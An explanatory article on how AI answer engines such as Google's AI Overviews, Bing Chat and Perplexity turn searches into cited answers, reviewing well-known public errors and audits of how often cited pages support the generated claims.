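# Answer engines and their responsibility to users: from ranked links to a single synthesized answer

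## What changes when a search engine writes the answer?

A web search engine keeps an index of pages and, when someone types a query, returns the pages its software scores as most relevant. For most of the web's history, search engines showed these pages as a ranked list of links, each with a title, a site name and a short extract. The company running the engine chose and ordered the links, while the person searching decided which pages to open and which to believe.

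An answer engine takes a question, retrieves web pages and writes one answer with citations. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and treats "generative search engine" as a synonym. The best-known examples are Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT search and Perplexity. Because a person can read the answer without opening any of the pages behind it, the company that runs the engine now has to make judgments that readers used to make themselves, such as whether to trust a source and what to make of two sources that disagree.

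### From ranked links to written answers

Google moved toward direct answers gradually. In 2012 it introduced knowledge panels, which are boxes of facts from a database about a person, place or thing. Featured snippets followed in 2014. Google copies these word for word from a single web page and places them above the ranked results, with a link to the page. A featured snippet can be wrong, or misleading without its context, but the reader can see whose words it quotes.

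Generated answers broke that connection, since the text is new and no single page contains it. Perplexity, a start-up, launched in December 2022 with cited answers as its whole product. Microsoft opened Bing Chat in February 2023, combining an OpenAI language model with the Bing index and adding numbered footnotes. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, the next month. In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews to its ordinary results page in the United States, and within days users were sharing absurd examples, including advice to put glue on pizza. OpenAI added search to ChatGPT that October. Google released AI Mode, a conversational interface that replaces the list of links with a generated answer, on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying US subscribers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*).

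Unlike chatbots, AI Overviews reach people who haven't chosen to use them, because the summary appears above everything else in an ordinary search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) suggests that many users may not realize that software wrote what they are reading. By Google's own count for June 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). Google's chief executive reported more than one billion monthly users for AI Mode (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), which includes anyone who used it even once in a month. AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the analytics company Similarweb reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

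Pichai told investors in July 2026 that Google had joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. A month later, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, described a test in which some searches showed the full generated answer at once, with a box for follow-up questions already open and the ranked results far down the page. Until then, an AI Overview had been a short extract with a "Show more" button. Most research on AI Overviews measured that shorter version, so it may understate how much of the page the generated text now takes up. Queries in AI Mode are also about three times as long as traditional ones, according to a statement by Pichai that Kanchwala relays in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

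### From question to cited answer

Google's documentation and measurements by outside researchers show fairly well how a question becomes an answer, although the details vary between products and the companies keep much of the process private. The main thing to track at each stage is a claim's provenance, meaning which page it came from, who wrote it, and through what steps it reached the answer.

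The first step is deciding whether to generate an answer. This step rarely matters for AI Mode and Perplexity, which exist to produce answers. On the ordinary results page, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, an AI Overview appears only when Google's systems determine that it is "additive to classic Search". Google has also said that it wants high confidence in the quality of the response and that it withholds AI Overviews on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. As Xu and colleagues point out, it has not published the thresholds or the list of topics. A missing AI Overview might reflect low confidence, a restricted topic or a query that links already served well, and users can't tell which from the page.

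Outside researchers can only infer Google's rules for showing AI Overviews from the results they see. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 46.1% of trending searches about hobbies and leisure, 26.6% of those about health and 7.5% of those about politics. They read the low political figure as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion. But in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) got an AI Overview for 93.8% of the political queries they tried. Phrasing probably explains much of this gap. A trending political search is often just a name in the news, and in Xu and colleagues' data, two-word queries of any kind produced an AI Overview only 3.4% of the time. The 7.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that Google withholds AI Overviews because a topic is political.

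Once the system is going to answer, the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, gave the same account and said the system merges the results into one answer, Search Engine Journal reports. Nick Fox, the Google senior vice president responsible for search, has said a single AI Mode request can involve tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches, according to Rijo.

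Fan-out can help a user who would never have thought of the chemical-free option. It also determines what evidence the answer can draw on. None of the three searches in Google's example covers which weeds are growing or whether local rules allow the herbicide. Someone searching by hand might also forget to check, but they would know what they had typed and could notice the omission. With fan-out, the model writes the searches, and the answer may not show them.

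The system then retrieves pages for each sub-query. This is the start of grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from retrieved documents instead of from what it memorized in training. Google says its core ranking systems fetch the pages from the ordinary search index. But Rijo describes experiments by a marketing agency, DEJAN, which suggested that AI Mode uses a faster retrieval layer with lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed this.

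The pages behind an AI Overview are mostly not the pages listed below it, so a reader who treats those links as its sources will often be looking at the wrong pages. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. AI Overviews and ranked results for the same query averaged 0.18. For comparison, an AI Overview citing eight pages above a list of ten results would score 0.2 if three pages appeared in both (3 divided by 15). Xu and colleagues found more overlap, with about 30% of the cited domains absent from the first page of results. The two findings are more compatible than they appear, because Xu and colleagues counted whole sites while Grossman and colleagues counted individual pages, and the Jaccard score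 also falls for every ranked page that the AI Overview doesn't cite.

Rank disappears at this stage too. Position in a list is a crude signal, but it shows which page the engine scored highest, and a paragraph that blends eight pages doesn't. Some pages are also missing because their owners opted them out of generated answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a setting that lets a site do this without affecting its ranking elsewhere in Search. If the best specialist site on lawns opts out, it can still appear among the ranked results, but the answer above them will leave it out without telling the reader.

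Retrieval also varies from one run to the next. Sielinski, who works for IQRush, sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's search and Google's Gemini, repeating them once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources changed substantially between runs. Sielinski found that the cited pages themselves were largely stable, so most of the variation came from the engines. Ranked results also shift, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews varied more when they ran the same query twice. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different sources, and someone who goes back to check an answer may not find it again.

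A retrieved page can be long and cover several subjects, so the system has to pick out the passages relevant to the question. Google tells site owners they don't need to split their pages into small chunks, because its systems can find "the relevant piece". But a passage taken from a page can lose context given elsewhere on it, such as the date at the top, the region the advice applies to, the writer's qualifications, or the exceptions in the next paragraph. For example, Xu and colleagues describe an AI Overview that gave around 10:30 p.m. Eastern time as the end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony. One cited source did have that time, but for the 2025 ceremony.

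Next the model writes the text, and it can leave out disagreement between sources. In another case from Xu and colleagues, one cited source gave the release year of the film *Good Grief* as 2023 and another gave 2024, but the AI Overview stated 2024 without mentioning the conflict. A film's release year matters little, but the same omission could do harm if two medical pages gave different doses. The model can also leave out who made a claim, so that one gardener's opinion or a manufacturer's sales copy reads like any other statement of fact.

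Grounding reduces a model's reliance on memory but does not eliminate it. Grossman and colleagues found that 56 of roughly 7,500 AI Overviews listed no sources. Even an answer with sources can contain statements that none of them support. To test for this, researchers break an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 atomic claims from the average AI Overview and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. A claim counts as supported if the cited page states or clearly implies it, so a supported claim may still be false if the page is wrong.

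It is also harder to tell which model wrote the answer. Rijo traces a series of model changes in AI Mode, from a custom version of Gemini 2.0 at launch to August 2026, by which time practitioners and the trade press could not agree on which model was the default. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google removed the model's name from the AI Mode header in November. The name was useful to anyone who wanted to know whether last month's accuracy test still applied to this month's answers, though most people would not know what to do with it.

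Last come the citations, and there are two quite different ways to produce them.

A system can cite sources as it writes. It gives the model a numbered set of retrieved passages, and the model generates a reference number with each sentence. The cited passage was in the input when the model generated the sentence, so the citation is a plausible record of where the claim came from. But the model generates the number the same way it generates the words, so it can cite the wrong passage.

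Alternatively, the system can write the answer first and add citations afterwards. A separate step searches for a page that resembles or appears to confirm each finished sentence, then attaches the link. The page may have played no part in the writing. Readers can still use the link to check the claim. It is evidence that some page agrees with the sentence, but it doesn't show where the claim came from, so a claim the model drew from memory will look researched.

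A page linked in an answer may have supplied the claim, or the system may have found it alongside the claim. Both kinds of link look the same on the screen, and a product can mix them. Google says its models identify "more supporting web pages" while generating the response, which could include both kinds. The difference matters to publishers, who want credit for what they supplied, and to readers trying to trace a mistake to its source.

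Readers may not see all of an AI Overview's citations at first. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded that in April 2025 a desktop browser highlighted at most three sources next to an AI Overview, with a button for the rest, and a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". By spring 2026, the median AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data cited eight pages, and one cited 32.

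### One question, two kinds of page

The weedy lawn question from Google's guide is a good one to compare across both systems because it is ordinary and gardeners disagree about the answer. The comparison below illustrates the usual layout of each format and does not reproduce a real results page. Suppose the relevant pages come from a university's gardening advice service, a herbicide manufacturer, an organic gardening magazine and a forum.

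| What the reader can see | Ranked results | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sources | All four at once, each under its own site name. The manufacturer's interest in selling herbicide is plain from the name. | One text, with a few source links beside it or behind a button. |
| Dates | A date on some entries. For the others the reader has to open the page. | Usually none in the text. Advice from different years can share a sentence. |
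| Disagreements | Partly visible, where one title recommends a herbicide and the next warns against it. | Visible only if the model writes the disagreement out. |
| Authors | The site's name on every entry. The writer's name and qualifications usually take a click. | Site names on the links. The writer seldom appears. |

The ranked list is better for provenance, but by less than its defenders sometimes imply. It names each source but shows very little of its content. To find out why the magazine and the manufacturer disagree, a reader has to open both pages and compare them, and many people would open only the top result. The generated answer presents the chemical and chemical-free methods together in a few seconds, when finding both might otherwise take three searches.

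An answer engine can combine advice from pages that do not belong together. Suppose a university page recommends applying a pre-emergent herbicide in spring to stop weed seeds from sprouting, and a forum post recommends sowing grass in spring to crowd the weeds out. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but a summary that recommends both would be bad advice, because most pre-emergent herbicides also stop grass seed from sprouting. A reader who checked the citations would find that each page supported its half of the summary. In a ranked list, the two suggestions would have stayed on separate pages as separate plans.

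Some of these losses are avoidable. An answer engine could print each source's date, name the writer, or open with the fact that gardeners disagree about herbicides, and the retrieved pages often contain this information. Other losses, such as the effect of a search the model never generated, would be hard to show users in any layout.

### How often AI Overviews appear

How much this matters to an ordinary person depends on how often a search produces a generated answer, and published estimates for AI Overviews vary widely. Another estimate comes from the field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which mainly measured how much AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results. The reduction was 38% in the April draft and 39.8% in the later figures that Agarwal (2026) presented in July.

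| Study | Queries | When | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 68,879 searches by a panel of 900 US adults | March 2025 (results pages collected 10–11 April) | about 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 real-user queries from an existing research collection | 7–8 December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Participants' own searches, US users of Chrome on desktop computers | 7 January to 10 February 2026 | about 42% |
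| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 13.7% |

Each row of the table describes a different set of queries, so the differences between rows are not evidence that Google greatly expanded AI Overviews during 2025 and then cut them back in the spring of 2026.

The trending queries are the clearest case. Xu and colleagues took them from Google Trends, which lists searches with a sudden rise in interest, and just over half concerned sports. People looking for a score or a player tend to type a couple of words, and only 4,198 of the 55,393 queries, under 8%, were questions. Questions produced an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. If half of the queries had been questions, the same two rates would have given an overall figure of about 37%, without any change in Google's behavior. Longer queries also produced AI Overviews more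 often, with a rate of 58.1% for those of six words or more.

Grossman and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of queries drives the result, because they tested several sets in one study. Their representative real-user queries gave 51.5%, complex questions from a Reddit forum gave 94.6%, shopping keywords gave 17.4%, and trending queries gave 8.1%. That last figure is closer to the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found, also using trending queries, than to any other figure in Grossman and colleagues' own study.

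Even the two studies of people's own searches, which look more comparable, differ in who took part. Agarwal and Sen recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. They accepted only people who used Chrome on a desktop computer as their main browser and whose recent history showed regular, varied browsing. Chapekis and colleagues, of the Pew Research Center, used a panel recruited by postal address to resemble the US adult population. They knew what their panelists had searched for in March 2025, but they collected the results pages themselves in April. Their 18% is therefore the share of those searches that produced an AI Overview in April, which may not be what the panelists saw. AI Overviews may well have become more common between that study and Agarwal and Sen's, but the gap between 18% and 42% doesn't measure the increase.

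Google rejected the Pew research when it first came out in July 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, the company called the set of queries skewed and unrepresentative of Search traffic. Any sample of 900 people is open to a similar complaint, though Pew did more to make its sample representative than the other studies here. The same article reports that about 58% of the panelists made at least one search during the month studied that produced an AI-generated summary. The 18% figure is a share of searches, not people, so summaries can appear on fewer than one search in five and still reach most of the people who search.

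For someone in the United States who searches from a desktop computer, 42% is probably the closest of these estimates to everyday experience in early 2026, and anyone who types full questions can expect a higher share. Establishing a trend would require measuring the same queries, or the same panel, repeatedly. Xu and colleagues have come closest so far, with a daily record kept for 40 days. It shows short spikes around events such as the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II moon mission, but otherwise no steady rise or fall.

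## What did the early public errors reveal?

The first errors to attract wide attention were in Google's demonstration of Bard and Microsoft's demonstration of the new Bing, held within a day or so of each other in February 2023. AI Overviews produced the glue and rocks advice soon after their US launch in May 2024, and in January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation of their medical answers. The products of 2023 and 2024 are long out of date, so their mistakes are poor evidence of how well today's engines read a document. Those mistakes are still useful because outsiders could compare the answers with the sources and work out, at least roughly, where each one went wrong.

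### Bard and the first picture of an exoplanet

In Google's advertisement, a user asked Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a 9-year-old, as Olson reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023). Bard wrongly credited Webb with the "very first pictures" of any planet beyond our solar system. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile captured the first such image in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, erasing about $100 billion in market value.

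Bard's false claim closely resembles a true one. In September 2022, NASA (2022) announced that "for the first time" astronomers had used Webb to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. NASA meant a first for Webb, and noted further down the same post that the Hubble telescope had taken such images earlier. IFLScience suggested that headlines about this announcement caused Bard's error, which is plausible, though nothing ties the answer to a particular page. People make the same kind of mistake. In retelling the story for Fortune, Gordon (2023), *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, changed the first picture of an exoplanet to the first discovery of one.

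Google responded that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that it was starting a program with outside testers that week.

### Bing and Gap's accounts

Microsoft's demonstration is more informative because Bing was summarizing a known document. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, asked it for the key takeaways from the clothing company Gap's latest quarterly results. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked the answer against those results in a dkb.blog post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). The table compares Bing's answer with Gap Inc.'s earnings release (2022). "Adjusted" figures leave out one-off items, such as the cost of ending the Yeezy Gap line.

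| Item | Bing's answer | Gap's release |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | A possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |

Bing made two kinds of error here. The correct and incorrect gross margins appear next to each other in one sentence of the release, so Bing probably had the right passage but put the "adjusted" label on the wrong number. But Brereton could not find 5.9% or $0.42 anywhere in the document. Bing then compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, and gave Lululemon's gross margin as 58.7% instead of 55.9%. A viewer would have seen a neat comparison in which many of the numbers for both companies were wrong.

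Brereton's check contained a mistake too. He faulted Bing for stating that Gap's merchandise margin had fallen by 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points), but that is the correct adjusted figure.

Something similar happened with another question from the demonstration, about the pros and cons of the top-selling pet vacuums. Bing listed a "short cord length of 16 feet" as a drawback of a Bissell handheld model and cited an article about a cordless vacuum. Brereton first called the description completely made up. However, Bissell also sold a corded version under the same name, and the programmer Simon Willison, who had repeated the criticism, added a correction saying that its cord is 16 feet long. Bing had apparently described the corded version but cited an article about the cordless one.

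Microsoft told reporters it had analyzed Brereton's findings and expected mistakes during a preview, according to ABC 17 News. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of public testing, the company said it planned to give the model four times as much grounding data for questions such as those about numbers in financial reports, and was considering a control that would let users choose between precision and creativity. More source text might help if the model had seen only part of Gap's release, but it is a less obvious remedy for the gross margin error, where the model seems to have had the right sentence already.

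### Glue and rocks

The best-known AI Overview errors came from real sources. When asked "How many rocks should I eat?", Google's system replied that the right rocks "can be good for you because they contain minerals". Fortune (2024) traced this advice to a satirical article in the Onion. Another AI Overview recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep cheese on a pizza.

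Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained both cases in *AI Overviews: About last week* at the end of May 2024. Almost nobody writes seriously about eating rocks, which left what Reid called a "data void". A geological software company had republished the satire, and the AI Overview linked to that copy. The glue advice came from sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. In the rocks case, grounding worked as Google designed it. The answer was absurd, but it met the definition of a supported claim because the cited page did recommend eating rocks.

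Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humor as sources, reduced the use of forum posts where they might mislead, and tightened the conditions for showing AI Overviews on health topics. These changes did not end the problem. About two weeks later, on 12 June, Fortune described the glue advice as still going strong. After the *Guardian*'s 2026 investigation, Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* noted that AI Overviews had also invented meanings for nonexistent idioms and got the current year wrong. A query about a nonexistent idiom is very close to the kind of nonsensical query Google had tried to detect.

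### Medical answers

For its January 2026 investigation, the *Guardian* ran a range of health searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal summarized the findings in *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One AI Overview listed a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Another advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment.

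The pancreatic cancer answer is hard to classify because published advice on eating fat conflicts. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* tells patients that the cancer itself is no reason to avoid any food. It recommends cooking with high-fat foods for those who have lost weight, and taking more enzyme capsules with fattier meals. But UCLA Health, an American hospital system, lists high-fat meats and cheeses among foods to avoid, and *Pancreatic Cancer Diet and Nutrition*, from the American cancer-care network Sarah Cannon, advises against fried, greasy and fatty foods. It isn't known which pages the AI Overview used. If it used pages like the two American ones, the summary may have matched its sources and still given harmful advice to a patient who was losing weight.

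British health organizations had already collected some of the same examples and described them in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* after a meeting of 70 organizations in March 2025. When someone asked for the normal range of liver blood tests, the AI Overview gave figures that were accurate only for adult men. Three of its references were American and one was Indian, and the British Liver Trust warned that ranges from those countries could differ from British ones by up to a factor of 10. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so they might skip a follow-up appointment after seeing a reassuring range.

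Google told the *Guardian* that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the answers it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful. Then, on 11 January, it removed some of the overviews. Edwards (2026) reported in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws* that Google had disabled specific queries. Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of "Dangerous" Medical Information* describes the liver test question as one of the *Guardian*'s examples. In 2024 Reid had written that Google doesn't simply fix queries "one by one". Disabling a query protects people who type those words, but it doesn't correct whatever produced the bad answer, and the same fault could affect a differently worded question.

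### Which step failed

The cases fall into five types. Outsiders have to infer which step failed from the finished answer, so some of these classifications are uncertain. For example, a figure that looks invented might have come from a document the engine didn't cite.

| Type of error | Step that probably failed | Examples | Would ranked results have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported invention | Writing the text | Gap's 5.9% operating margin | Yes. The reader would have opened Gap's release and found no such figure. |
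| Misread source | Writing from the right passage | Gap's gross margin; probably Bard's telescope claim | Partly. The reader sees the original wording but can misread it too. |
| Joke or forum post taken as fact | Choosing pages | Rocks; glue | Usually. The site's name or the tone of the page gives it away. |
| Statement stripped of its conditions | Picking out the passage, or writing from it | Liver test ranges | Partly. The conditions may appear only on the full page, or on a different one. |
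| Two entities confused | Matching passages to the right subject | Corded and cordless vacuums | Only a little. Both products have the same name. |

The charities' report adds clearer examples of several types. One AI Overview falsely stated that the Lullaby Trust, a charity that advises parents on safe infant sleep, had worked with a company called Purflo on a baby bed. The charity could find no page that said this, which suggests the system made it up. Mind, a mental health charity, found an answer stating that a manic episode lasts for a week, when an episode has to last *at least* a week to count as mania. Omitting "at least" could lead someone to wait for the episode to pass instead of seeking help. Another summary treated two separate diagnoses, primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis, as stages of one illness. The MS Society got that answer corrected by publishing a page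 that addressed the question directly, but it had found the error only by chance.

Ranked links have the clearest advantage over generated answers when the engine invents something. They can lead to a false page, but they cannot show a profit margin that no page contains. They also help when a source's name gives readers a reason to doubt it, since a cooking tip looks much less authoritative under the name of a discussion forum. They help less with the rocks article, because its copy appeared on a geological software company's site, and that name might have made it look more credible until the reader opened the page.

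A list of links would have helped less with the telescope claim. NASA titled its announcement "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World", and someone skimming results could easily have taken that to mean the first image by any telescope. A list might have shown the conflicting British and American advice on pancreatic cancer and diet side by side, but only if both ranked near the top.

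### How well the companies' replies hold up

Reid's point that such queries were rare is persuasive for the rocks question, which practically nobody had asked before the screenshots spread. It doesn't apply to questions about liver blood tests, which British family doctors commonly order. According to the charities, patients often receive the results without an explanation and look them up online. Reid also put Google's traffic at billions of queries a day, so even a fault that affected one query in a million would occur thousands of times daily.

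Reid also reported that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. The policies cover harmful or obscene material, among other things, and an ordinary factual mistake need not break them, so this figure is not an error rate. Counting unique queries also gives a question that one person asked the same weight as one that a million people asked.

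Google was partly right about faked screenshots. It said that alarming answers about smoking while pregnant, leaving dogs in cars and depression had never appeared, but Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews after telling users to eat rocks* had listed the smoking answer as real. Google admitted that the glue and rocks answers were genuine. Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* described some of the other answers as dangerous or harmful falsehoods and also noted the fakes.

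Reid encouraged people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. But failing to reproduce an answer doesn't show that someone faked it, because AI Overviews vary from one run to the next, as the *Guardian* also found, and Google may have changed or removed the answer in the meantime. The 2026 complaint was instead that screenshots were incomplete. Cropping can hide a caveat or a link, but a recommendation to consult a doctor would not make the liver ranges correct for women.

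Microsoft said that users liked Bing's citations because they made answers easier to check. Brereton used one to discover the problem with the vacuum. But CNN found that Bing also credited information to sources that did not contain it, according to Gordon. Links are most useful for catching invented or misread claims, because the reader can open the page and see that the claim is missing. If the page is wrong, or right only for other patients, opening it may make the reader more confident in bad advice. For example, someone who checked the pancreatic cancer answer against UCLA Health's list would have found that the two agreed.

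Google's most general defense, in both 2024 and 2026, was that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. Reid gave no figure for either. Even if the two are equally accurate, errors in AI Overviews may be harder to spot, since a featured snippet of the rocks article would have shown the satirist's own words.

### What anecdotes can establish

One genuine example is enough to prove that a type of failure exists. The rocks answer shows that a retrieved page can support a foolish claim, and the Gap summary shows that an engine could misstate a document it was asked to summarize. Repeated examples can also show that a fix was incomplete.

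Examples collected this way cannot give an error rate, however many there are. People on social media were looking for funny failures and had little reason to share correct answers. The charities' report likewise gathers answers that worried them and does not count the sound ones. Measuring an error rate requires choosing the queries in advance and checking every answer, as in the studies that measure how often cited pages support the text. This selection bias is less of a concern with the February 2023 demonstrations, because the companies chose the questions and had every reason to pick ones that their products answered well. But two demonstrations are far too few for an estimate.

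Anecdotes are also a poor guide to harm. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the harm. If so, a lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that the bad medical answers did no damage. The answers alone also don't show that anyone followed them.

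Health charities are now asking for that kind of evidence. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* describes an open letter that 115 British organizations signed in November 2026. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, said the letter asks the government for safety standards and for monitoring of how AI-generated health information affects patient safety.

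## How often do the cited pages support the answer?

Since 2023, several groups have measured how often the pages an answer engine cites support its claims, and their results vary widely. For AI Overviews alone, estimates range from about half of claims to 89%. Much of the gap comes from which questions the auditors asked and what they counted as support, so the percentages mean little to a reader who doesn't know the methods.

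### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another.

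In a made-up example, an engine gives a four-sentence answer to a question about sowing a lawn, with five citations to pages A to E.

| Sentence in the answer | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early autumn is the best time to sow grass. | A agrees. B is about lawnmowers. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Water daily and keep off the new grass for a month. | C covers only the watering, D only the keeping off. | Yes, by C and D together | 2 of 2 |
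| Ryegrass sprouts in about a week and bluegrass in about three. | E covers only ryegrass. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Seed is cheaper in autumn. | No citation | No | None to count |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Pages C and D each support half of the same sentence, and both count because together they support all of it. Page E supports half of another sentence, but no cited page supports the other half, so it doesn't count under Liu and colleagues' rule.

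An engine could score well on one measure and very badly on the other. If it attached every page on the web to every sentence, recall would be high and precision close to zero. An engine that cited one sentence correctly and left the next ten without citations would have 100% precision but only 9% recall.

### True is not the same as supported

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. A statement can be true or false whether or not the cited page supports it, and the difference between truth and support matters most to someone who opens the link.

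| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Checking confirms it. | The reader finds no confirmation and may wrongly reject it. |
| **The claim is false** | Checking makes the reader more confident in a mistake. | Checking can expose the problem. |

The advice to eat rocks was false, but the cited page supported it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes an answer that was both false and unsupported. The question was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organization's website, which lists Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The same article reports that an AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The correct year was 1986, and one of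 the links was a Facebook post that gave no opening date. If the AI Overview had answered 1986 and cited only that post, the answer would have been true but unsupported.

Citation audits catch only claims that the cited page doesn't support. A false claim passes if it accurately repeats a bad page, and so does a true claim that misleads because of who made it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review without mentioning the payment. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, also raises the question of whether a source is adequate for the particular reader. For example, a page of liver test ranges for men would not be adequate for a woman.

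### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four engines (Bing Chat, Perplexity, YouChat and NeevaAI) in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people, hired online and screened with a qualifying test, judged the answers. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in an answer were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

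Recall varied widely by engine and type of question. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, while the other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was 63.4% for Google searches that had a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the engines wrote unsupported sentences when retrieval found nothing that answered the question directly.

Bing Chat had the best precision, 89.5%, and the lowest ratings for helpfulness. It often copied its sources closely, and copied text is almost certain to be supported by its source even when it doesn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution. Across the engines, higher precision went with lower perceived usefulness (a correlation of −0.96), but there were only four data points. These results are for early 2023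 products and are now mainly of historical interest.

Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup to automatically check whether cited sources support the answers to medical questions. *Nature Communications* published their paper in 2025, but the figures here come from the team's account of the preprint, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). They based 1,200 questions on a reference work for physicians, Mayo Clinic pages and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They then split the answers from five models into statements and had GPT-4 compare each statement with every source the answer cited. Physicians reviewed hundreds of these statement-source pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

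GPT-4 with web search was the best system, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it provided. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. It did worst on the Reddit questions, where 30% of its answers were fully supported. It once recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator and cited a source that covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents.

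*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Salesforce researchers, tested nine systems in August 2025. Some were ordinary answer engines, and others were "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. Of the 303 questions, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. A statement relevant to the question counted as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer backed it.

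In the search modes of You.com and Perplexity, between 23% and 47% of relevant statements were unsupported. The deep research modes varied much more, from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity, with Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode at 90.2%. GPT-5's rate was 58.9% in its ordinary search mode, so the longer process seems to have helped in that case.

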